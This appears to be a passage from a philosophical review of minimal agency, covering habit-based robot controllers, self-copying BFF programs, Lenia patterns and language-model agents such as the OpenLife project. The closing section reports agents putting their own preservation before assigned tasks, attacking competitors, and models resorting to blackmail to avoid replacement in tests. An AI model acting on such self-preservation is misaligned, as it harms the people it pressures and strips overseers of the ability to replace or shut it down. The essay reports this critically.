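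Suppose, with invented numbers, that each walk adds 1 to the strength of a path, regrowth removes a tenth of its strength each day, and people follow it only while its strength is above 5. With one walk a day, the strength levels off at 10. If the walks stop for a week, the strength falls below 5, so people no longer follow the path and regrowth erases it.

In the model, a controller connecting a simulated robot's sensors and motors takes the place of the grass. It stores past combinations of sensor and motor states and, for each one, how it was changing and a weight that helps determine its influence. When the robot returns to a similar combination, the controller makes the motors behave much as they did before. Repetition makes the behaviour more likely, and under some conditions a loop of sensing and moving sustains itself.

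In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) applied Barandiaran and colleagues' definition to these loops. He argued that some of them are autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. The individual is the pattern of activity rather than the robot, because the programmer supplies the robot.

In reviewing the definition, Egbert pointed out that asymmetry and normativity interact. They are hard to judge separately in a habit. Almost any movement changes what the robot senses next, so a movement counts as the habit's own doing largely because it helps keep the habit going. Egbert also compared the loops' adaptation with metabolism-independent and metabolism-based chemotaxis. A habit seems closer to the metabolism-based kind, because the loop that has to persist also steers the robot.

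Woolford and Egbert (2022), in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, report the criticism that models like this one are too simple to account for intelligent behaviour, which would need a growing network of habits. Their controller strengthens or weakens stored movements according to whether they support a larger structure of coordinated movements. A simulated robot used it to learn to tell objects apart, but they specified that structure in advance, so the standard by which the robot learned was only partly its own.

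The loops run through the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings, which makes it hard to say where the individual ends. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, object to fixing an agent's boundary before asking whether it modulates its coupling with the environment. They think the boundary may shift as the agent acts. Their simplest model is a loop of three units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. They use a quantity called Φ, which measures how far a group of units works as a whole that cannot be split without loss. ΔΦ is the value for the sensor and motor alone minus the value for all three units, and their tentative measure of agency is

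$$A = \langle|\Delta\Phi|\rangle - |\langle\Delta\Phi\rangle|$$

The angle brackets denote an average over time. *A* is zero if ΔΦ is always 0.2, and 0.2 if ΔΦ is 0.2 half the time and −0.2 the other half. A positive *A* means that the most integrated group is sometimes the agent alone and sometimes the agent together with its environment. This happened only when the motor's influence on the sensor was intermediate. When that influence was much stronger, the agent was practically blind to its surroundings.

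This measure may capture how an agent opens and closes its contact with the world. But nothing in the model can wear out or fall apart, so a system can score well without maintaining itself. The measure could therefore supplement the requirement of individuality but couldn't replace it.

### Programs that only copy themselves

Self-copying programs can arise from random code and spread widely without maintaining themselves. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. They mainly used BFF, a family of tiny programming languages. In the basic version, only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, which move two pointers, change or copy single bytes, and create loops.

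In each round, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair into one string and runs it. It then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup. Programs can overwrite themselves and their partners, so one that happens to copy itself into the other half of the string leaves two copies. The researchers did not reward programs for copying themselves.

They detected takeovers by compressing the soup, because many copies of one program compress much further than random code. Self-replicators took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. They took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs of 128 rounds, so replicators were seldom there from the start. When the researchers planted one hand-written replicator, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs, partly because a partner's code can destroy a lone copy. Takeovers were about as common without random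 mutation. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

Some of the same researchers have since revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, test each program directly by running it and its offspring beside random strings for five generations. Roughly, a program counts as a self-replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved. This lets them distinguish the appearance of the first replicator from its spread.

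| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, about half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so two pointers 64 places apart are at matching positions in the two programs. Replicators appeared faster through interaction than in completely random code, and faster still in random code with a better mix of bytes. But they need interaction to spread.

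How easily replicators arise also depends on how much built-in support the programming language provides for copying. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest replicator they could write in it was 60 bytes long. No replicators arose in billions of executions, although hand-written ones often took over when the researchers added them.

*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that BFF programs run on a fixed interpreter, the software that carries out their instructions. The interpreter plays much the same role as the enzyme that copied Spiegelman's RNA. Other artificial replicators do more of the copying themselves. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes cellular automata in the tradition of John von Neumann and Christopher Langton, where the underlying rule is comparatively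 simple and the replicator's layout contains the machinery that builds the copy.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues treat the takeover by self-replicators as the transition from "pre-life" to "life". This may be useful for marking a change in the whole soup, but an individual BFF program does little that resembles self-maintenance. Like a rock and unlike a flame, it persists without any activity of its own, staying in memory until a mutation or another program changes it. It doesn't repair itself if a mutation damages it. An intact program may overwrite it, but this replaces the damaged individual instead of saving it.

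### A program with a switch

Programs that copy themselves can evolve something like a regulator. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real processor. They tested whether each program could calculate a given polynomial. Programs that passed were more likely to interact with a partner but still had to copy themselves.

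The earliest successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could do the calculations, so the number of tasks solved fell. Later replicators used a built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory. Setting it up took only a few bytes, which left room for the calculation.

The researchers also imposed what they call a metabolic cost. A program that passed the test in *k* steps got the chance to interact with probability

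$$p = 1 - C\,\frac{k}{512}$$

where *C* sets the size of the penalty. If *C* is 0.3, a program that runs for all 512 steps has a probability of 0.7, while one that stops after 64 steps has a probability of about 0.96. Programs consistently evolved to halt once they had the answer.

In a minority of runs, programs evolved to halt during the test but not when interacting with a partner. They halted only if one of the processor's registers (small stores for numbers) was not zero. This register held the input during the test and zero during an interaction.

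This switch resembles the lac operon more than anything in the Lenia patterns does. A specific signal triggers a small part of the program, which changes what the rest does. The number in the register doesn't affect the resources the program needs to run, so the link between signal and response is arbitrary. The response can also be wrong, because the inputs range from 0 to 15, and when the input is 0, the program carries on as if it had met a partner.

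But the switch helps the program to get copied, not to maintain or repair itself, and the researchers chose to impose the penalty it avoids. Autonomy theorists hold that an adaptive agent needs both self-maintenance and a regulator. The Lenia patterns lack a regulator, and these programs, though they have a rudimentary one, don't maintain themselves.

### The cost of upkeep

One can object that even the Lenia patterns don't maintain themselves. Unlike a living cell, a Lenia pattern doesn't have to obtain energy, because the computer supplies it. The computer also makes the same calculation at every point of the grid, so an empty grid takes as much calculation as one containing a pattern.

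The computer also enforces the rules. No pattern has to do anything to keep the growth functions working, and they would stay the same if every pattern died. If these rules are the constraints that hold a pattern together, there is no closure, because the rules don't depend on the pattern. Hamon and colleagues themselves cite Moreno as a critic of using cellular automata as minimal models of living things.

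Defenders can reply that Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions concern organisation, not material. As Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, the conditions also don't mention being alive. Defenders can add that a bacterium does nothing to keep the laws of physics in force. If Lenia's rules are the pattern's physics, we should look for upkeep inside the grid, and the computer's electricity supply is irrelevant.

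The dispute over whether a simulation can contain a real agent is partly about what agency requires. If an agent must do physical work to maintain itself, as Kauffman holds, a simulated agent isn't a real one, just as a simulated flame doesn't warm the room. If an agent needs only a network of processes that sustain one another and regulate their interactions with their surroundings, a simulation could contain a real one, in the same way that a program copying itself in a simulation leaves two real copies in the computer's memory.

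The reply resolves the complaint about electricity, but patterns in Lenia need very little from their simulated world to persist. They need no food, and the rules allow matter to appear or vanish. Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacteria are better in this respect, because their metabolism runs down without food, although the programmers supplied their bodies. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding food, energy and the conservation of matter in future work. A version of Lenia called Flow Lenia already conserves matter, so different kinds of pattern can compete for it.

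Lenia's rules also fit particular patterns more closely than physical laws do. The same physics allows bacteria, flames and stones, so to explain why a bacterium persists, we have to describe its organisation. In the Lenia study, the search adjusted the rules along with the starting pattern. Hamon and colleagues think the resulting rules tend to encode, grow and maintain a particular shape. Even a simple disc could sometimes develop into that shape, though smaller or more symmetrical discs often died. The rules therefore seem to contain some of the organisation that, in a bacterium, would belong to the organism.

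A better test would fix the rules first, without tailoring them to any particular pattern, and then see whether a pattern arose that had to gather scarce matter to rebuild itself. Such a pattern could meet Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions. Kauffman would still have a reason to exclude it, because it would only represent a work cycle.

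## Robots and language-model agents

A robot does physical work and drains its battery, so the objection that a simulated pattern's activity is only represented does not apply to it. Whether it is an agent depends on how its activity relates to its construction. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argue that in the simplest organisms activity and construction are two aspects of one organisation, separable only in thought. A bacterium's swimming is as much a part of its metabolism as building its membrane, because both transform matter and energy in the same ways.

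Some larger organisms that depend on moving about develop a specialised system for sensing and moving, such as a nervous system. The metabolism still has to build and feed the nerve cells, but it doesn't determine the signals they send. This resembles offline regulation in a bacterium, on the scale of a whole animal.

Robots sense and move, but they don't construct themselves. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has a circuit that monitors the battery and makes the robot stop cleaning and return to its dock when the charge falls below a set level. This circuit meets four of Bich and colleagues' five requirements for regulation: it is separate from the wheels and brushes it controls, a specific change triggers it, it switches the robot to another way of working, and the switch deals with the shortage. It fails the remaining requirement, that the system make its own regulator. The robot doesn't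 make its wheels or motors either.

A flat battery leaves the robot inactive but undamaged, like a dormant bacterial spore. Unlike the spore, which resumes rebuilding itself when it revives, the robot continues to wear out once recharged.

Moreno and Etxeberria ask whether people could build an organisation like the natural one, and whether agency could instead rest on different principles. Moreno later argued that anyone who wants to make agents will ultimately have to study how biology produced them. This is good advice for builders who work from behaviour alone, because they could make the vacuum cleaner and stop there, unable to tell from its behaviour that anything was missing.

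It is less clear that studying biology is strictly necessary. The search that found sturdy moving patterns in Lenia needed only target positions and obstacles. But identifying what those patterns lacked required comparing them with cells, so biology may matter more for recognising an artificial agent than for producing one.

### What machines lack and what they could never have

*Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018) examines a claim by defenders of a biological concept of agency that robots are not agents and, for fundamental reasons, cannot be. If agency requires self-production, it is easy to show that present robots are not agents, because none makes its own motors and processors. Showing that robots cannot be agents requires an argument about every machine that anyone could build.

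Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an organism's primary goal is to go on existing, and that it has this goal because it makes itself. A program gets its task, data and computing environment from people, so it always works on somebody's behalf. Training it on huge amounts of data only makes the instructions less direct. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) add in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that people can give a machine something that resembles a motive, but a real motive comes only from being in danger of falling apart.

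The argument is weakest where it infers that a goal is not the machine's own because people supplied it. If a chemist assembled a living cell, the cell would still need food for its own upkeep. The test should therefore be whether a system produces itself, regardless of who first made it, and anyone making the argument has to show that a program couldn't.

Jaeger accepts that programs can emulate self-production, as some cellular automata do, and can emulate systems whose operations rewrite their own rules. He points out that language models and other current AI systems don't work this way. This is a reason to think that these systems lack agency, but not that every program must.

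He then gives two reasons why even a self-producing program would fall short of agency. One is a mathematical argument, made by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others, that no simulation can capture everything an organism might do. A minimal agent doesn't need all of an organism's abilities, so the argument would matter here only if one of the missing abilities were necessary for agency.

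The other reason is that cells, unlike computers, do not separate software from hardware. Engineers keep the two as separate as possible so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, the "software" helps to make the "hardware" that runs it. Genes encode the enzymes that read genes, and these enzymes work only after folding into shape under conditions that the whole cell maintains.

That is a real difference between a cell and a laptop, but it seems to reflect how people use computers. Suppose a program ran a factory that mined metal, made chips and replaced the program's own worn processors. The program would then depend on hardware it had helped to make. Jaeger stresses that genes don't encode protein folding, which happens through physics. In the factory, too, molten metal would harden without an instruction for each atom. Nobody knows how to build such a factory, but storing programs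 in a computer's memory doesn't rule it out. If it existed, the whole factory would be the candidate for agency, since no single robot would maintain itself.

Jaeger defines a machine as a mechanism with a purpose imposed by an outside agent. By this definition a machine can't have goals of its own, but the self-maintaining factory might not count as a machine, and the definition doesn't rule out building such a factory. Jaeger expects that if anyone ever creates general intelligence artificially, it will come from a biological laboratory. His "cannot" therefore applies only to programs on ordinary computers.

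The performance of language models has weakened another of Jaeger's arguments, which concerns ambiguity and common sense. Jaeger and colleagues say that organisms live in a "large world", where clues are scarce and ambiguous and an organism must work out what is relevant before it can reason about it, whereas algorithms live in a "small world", where somebody has already defined every problem. In 2023 Jaeger concluded that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity or use common sense. But *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reports that language models can explain jokes and have passed common-sense tests designed to be especially hard for them. Jaeger can still make the narrower claim that a model's continued existence doesn't depend on reading an ambiguous sentence correctly, even when the sentence is relevant to a user's question.

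Soto and Sonnenschein argue that agency is inseparable from the materials of living things, because an organism's functions are inseparable from its particular proteins, membranes and DNA. A hammer, by contrast, can be made from many substances as long as it drives nails. Every agent we know of is made of these biological materials, which is a reason to expect difficulty with anything else. But every known agent would also be made of them if other materials could work and nobody had found them yet. Soto and Sonnenschein call machine agency unlikely, which is about as much as their evidence supports.

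They also say that when a machine seems to act, the agency belongs to the people who created it. This is plainly right about the vacuum cleaner. It also applies to a chess program that beats its programmers. The programmers couldn't have chosen its moves, but they set the goal by which those moves succeed or fail.

### Autonomy without life

Moreno and Etxeberria also asked whether agency could rest on different principles. Tomczyk argues that an agent must be autonomous but need not be alive. One of her cases is a person solving a problem with a smartphone or computer. She treats the two as one system because each step in the person's thinking depends on what the device has just done, and vice versa. She thinks this system can meet Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions even though it is not alive.

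Tomczyk grants that a person and phone together meet the criteria for agency because of the person, who can still act without the phone, whereas the phone alone pursues no goals. The case shows that an agent can have parts that aren't alive, but it doesn't show that something without living parts could be an agent.

She also lets the observer help decide where the system ends. Fred Cummins had applied this idea to the kitten warmed by its mother. If we treat the whole family of cats as the system, the source of the kitten's movement lies inside it, and the family might count as an agent. But the individuality condition was supposed to stop observers from choosing boundaries to suit themselves. To meet it, the family would need some organisation of its own that marked it off, and redrawing the boundary doesn't create that organisation.

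Tomczyk's examples of groups come closer to what is needed. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that a social system consists not of people but of communications, which give rise to further communications. If that were right, a network could in principle produce itself without any living component. John Mingers objected that Luhmann never explains how communications arise from the people who make them. Tomczyk's groups still include people, and she leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment. She expects that an artificial agent, if anyone builds one, will function like a living organism without being biologically alive. Such an agent would still have to maintain itself.

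Georgeon and Riegler (2019), in *CASH only*, propose a way for a machine to produce part of itself. In "motorsensory self-programming", the machine learns patterns of interaction from experience, tries them out internally and runs them as new processes. These processes change how the machine selects its behaviour, and the researchers argue that this could lead to genuine agency. Such a machine would make some of what governs it, unlike the vacuum cleaner. But autonomy also requires processes that would run down without one another. A robot's learned program usually stays in memory even if the robot never uses it, whereas the habits in Egbert and Barandiaran's model fade when unused.

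*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts instead from norms. It considers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards as it interacts with its surroundings. This captures part of normativity, because evaluation is built into the interaction, but someone other than the program chooses what earns the reward.

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, look for a value that would be intrinsic to the machine, and suggest a quantity called empowerment. It measures how much a machine's actions can affect what it will sense later:

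$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

*A* is the action, *S′* is the later state of the sensors, and *I* is the information that one carries about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor states the actions can produce. A robot on an open floor that can stay put or move in four directions has an empowerment of about 2.3 bits. In a dead end, where it can only stay or back out, its empowerment is 1 bit, and if its wheels are broken, its empowerment is zero.

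A robot that sought high empowerment would tend to avoid dead ends and damage without anyone giving it a task. Its empowerment would also depend on its own body, since different wheels and sensors would change the value. Still, a programmer would have to tell the robot to maximise empowerment, and it could score well without renewing its parts. It would be acting to keep its options open, which often helps a system survive but doesn't itself maintain the system.

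### Definitions that leave out self-production

Many accounts of AI agents don't require any of this. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets out five elements that a system must have, at least in part, to count as an agent:

- *Standing intent*: it holds commitments that last over time.
- *Situated perception*: it forms a picture of its circumstances.
- *Appraisal of significance*: it weighs what matters in the present situation.
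- *Constrained selection*: it chooses among the behaviours it is permitted.
- *Feedback and revision*: it changes in the light of what happens.

Ferreira's main example is a personal assistant that notices three things at once: an urgent warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. It has to decide whether to interrupt, and about what. In the theory, each commitment has a degree of readiness, λ, and the assistant considers acting on it only when

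$$\lambda > \vartheta$$

where ϑ is a bar that moves with the circumstances. Emergencies lower it, and sensitive or risky situations raise it. A thermostat also responds when a number crosses a threshold, but its threshold doesn't depend on any appraisal of the situation, so Ferreira excludes it.

An agent in this sense may get its goals from anywhere, and an owner keeps it running and can shut it down. Ferreira calls an agent autonomous if nobody holds an authorisation over it that they could revoke. One example is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. Moreno and his colleagues use the word differently, for a system that produces and maintains the conditions of its own existence, which the game program does not do.

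Ferreira's definition suits its purpose, which is to specify assistants that act when they should and remain answerable to their users. It is less helpful for finding the simplest possible agent. A bacterium perceives and adjusts, but it doesn't seem to have anything like a set of commitments that compete for priority, so the definition might exclude the one case that everyone else accepts. The definition also assumes that a system has goals, which is one of the things a theory of minimal agency has to explain.

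### A language-model agent

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text will continue. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed after training. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. Engineers turn a model into an "agent" by giving it an external memory, like the hero's notes, and ways to plan, check its output, use software tools and exchange messages with other models.

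Barandiaran and Almendros test language models against the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran had helped to devise. They conclude that a model fails individuality and normativity and only partly meets interactional asymmetry. By itself, a model only responds to prompts, but each piece of text it produces becomes part of its next input, and with memory and tools it can change the conditions under which it will later operate. They think memory and tools increase the asymmetry but do not satisfy the other two conditions.

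In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) describe a project they designed with Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency in mind, which makes it a demanding test case. They ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks without giving them tasks. Each agent had a fixed monthly budget for calls to the model, and the researchers treated running out as death. An agent woke at intervals, read files that described who it was and how it should act, did something such as posting online or looking for ways to earn money, and then updated its memory. The researchers removed standard instructions that discouraged self-preservation. They don't claim to have created artificial life.

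We can begin with who produces and maintains the agent's parts:

| Part | What it does for the agent | Who makes or maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Determine how the model continues a text | The developer that trained the model |
| Computers and electricity | Run the model and store the files | People and companies outside the agent |
| Online accounts | Let the agent deal with others | The researchers |
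| Software around the model | Wakes the agent, tracks its budget and connects its tools | Mostly the researchers, with some additions by the agents |
| Memory and self-description | Shape what the agent does when it next wakes | The agent, using software the researchers wrote |

The weights are a constraint because processing text leaves them unaltered. The agent depends on the weights, but they would be exactly the same if all six agents disappeared. The same is true of the computers, so there is no closure among the parts that produce most of the agent's behaviour.

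The files are more interesting because what an agent remembers affects how it describes itself, which affects what it does and so what it remembers next. Masumori and colleagues call this a limited "self-reconstructive loop". But unlike an enzyme, a file on a disk stays as it is if the agent never runs again. The agent's activity changes what the files contain but does little to keep them in existence, since others keep the disk working. One could reply that old notes become useless as circumstances change, much as an old enzyme stops working, but updating the notes still wouldn't maintain the disk.

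*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) answers a similar objection by saying that self-replication has never required an entity to build itself from scratch. That is true of replication, but it doesn't answer an objection about self-maintenance. The OpenLife agents, like viruses, depend on others for most of their construction.

Something like a regulator is easier to find. The setting that determines how often the agent wakes fits better than the model, which carries out nearly everything the agent does and is not a part dedicated to adjusting the rest. Early in the project, one agent woke every five minutes, even overnight, and used most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. At that stage the researchers did the regulating, by lengthening the interval. Later they let the agents change it themselves.

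Suppose, with invented numbers, that each waking costs 3 cents and the monthly budget is $60. An agent that wakes every five minutes wakes 288 times a day, spends $8.64 a day and runs out of money in about a week. If it wakes every half hour, it spends $1.44 a day and the money lasts about six weeks. Storing "30" uses no more of the budget than storing "5", so the setting's effect doesn't depend on what it costs to make. If the agent lengthened the interval whenever its money ran low, it would have a decoupled control, triggered by a specific change, that switched it to a way of working suited to the shortage. It would only partly meet the requirement that the system make its own regulator, because the agent would choose the number but people would have written the scheduler that uses it.

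Soto and Sonnenschein ask who would evaluate the success of an AI system's actions. For an ordinary coding agent, it is the user, who wanted working software. Barandiaran and Almendros trace the standard further back, to the measure of error that engineers use in training. Ferreira reports that agents now evaluate their progress and revise their plans until they judge the task complete, so Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that a model doesn't notice its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look no longer describes current agents. But an agent that checks its own work may still be applying someone else's standard, as the vacuum cleaner does when it checks its battery against a level that an engineer chose.

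In OpenLife, running out of money is supposed to be bad for the agent itself, but at present this depends heavily on a rule the researchers wrote. When an agent exhausts its budget, its files and the model's weights needn't change, so someone could add money and restart it from where it stopped, which nobody can do with a cell that has fallen apart.

The standard would depend less on the researchers if an agent had to rent its own computer with money it had earned, from a company that deleted the files of customers who stopped paying. Part of this arrangement already exists, since one of the OpenLife agents has earned some income from outside the project. Under the full arrangement, failing to earn would destroy the agent's memory and self-description, whether or not anyone had decided to call this death. The agent would then have a better claim to a norm of its own, because what it needed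 would follow from how it kept going. It still wouldn't produce the model or the computer, so on the organisational account it would lack the constitutive organisation that an agent needs.

The agents' own words are poor evidence of whether they maintain themselves. After the trouble with waking, one agent named itself Sami and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to the next self to wake up. Masumori and colleagues don't treat this as proof of a stable identity. The human writing used to train language models includes many reflections on memory and death, and the researchers acknowledge that the agents could find out about the project's aims. We have to judge whether an agent maintains itself by what would stop working if it did nothing.

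### Skill at long tasks

None of this depends on how capable the agent is. Masumori and colleagues describe coding agents as carrying out long, multi-step tasks, and call this "sophisticated automation, not autonomy". Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar distinction. They call what a machine does an operation and what an agent does an action, and use "task" for work that either could do. Booking a flight is a task, and a machine's booking is still an operation even if the machine does it better than a person.

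In 2024 Barandiaran and Almendros thought it too early to say whether language models could operate even as if they were agents, because small errors can accumulate when nobody intervenes. For example, if each step of a task succeeds 98 per cent of the time and any mistake makes the whole task fail, a 50-step task succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time. If the agent catches and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, the success rate rises to about 90 per cent. Such checking helps explain how agents can now sustain long tasks, and it makes them far more useful, but it doesn't change who maintains the weights or who wanted the task done.

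A bacterium cannot complete the tasks given to robots or language-model agents, but it still meets the organisational criteria. A machine that rebuilt all its own parts might be unable to do anything else useful. A ranking of systems by the length of the tasks they complete would be largely unrelated to a ranking by how much of themselves they produce.

A system that isn't an agent in this sense can still be unsafe. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of self-made norms may be a safety feature, since a system that could create its own norms might rebel. But Masumori and colleagues cite a simulation in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put their own preservation before their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors. They also cite tests by the AI company Anthropic in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. These models did not produce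 or maintain themselves. A system may resist being switched off because staying on helps it to finish a task, or because it has learned from human writing how threatened people behave. Under either explanation, the blackmail is just as harmful even if nothing is at stake for the system itself.
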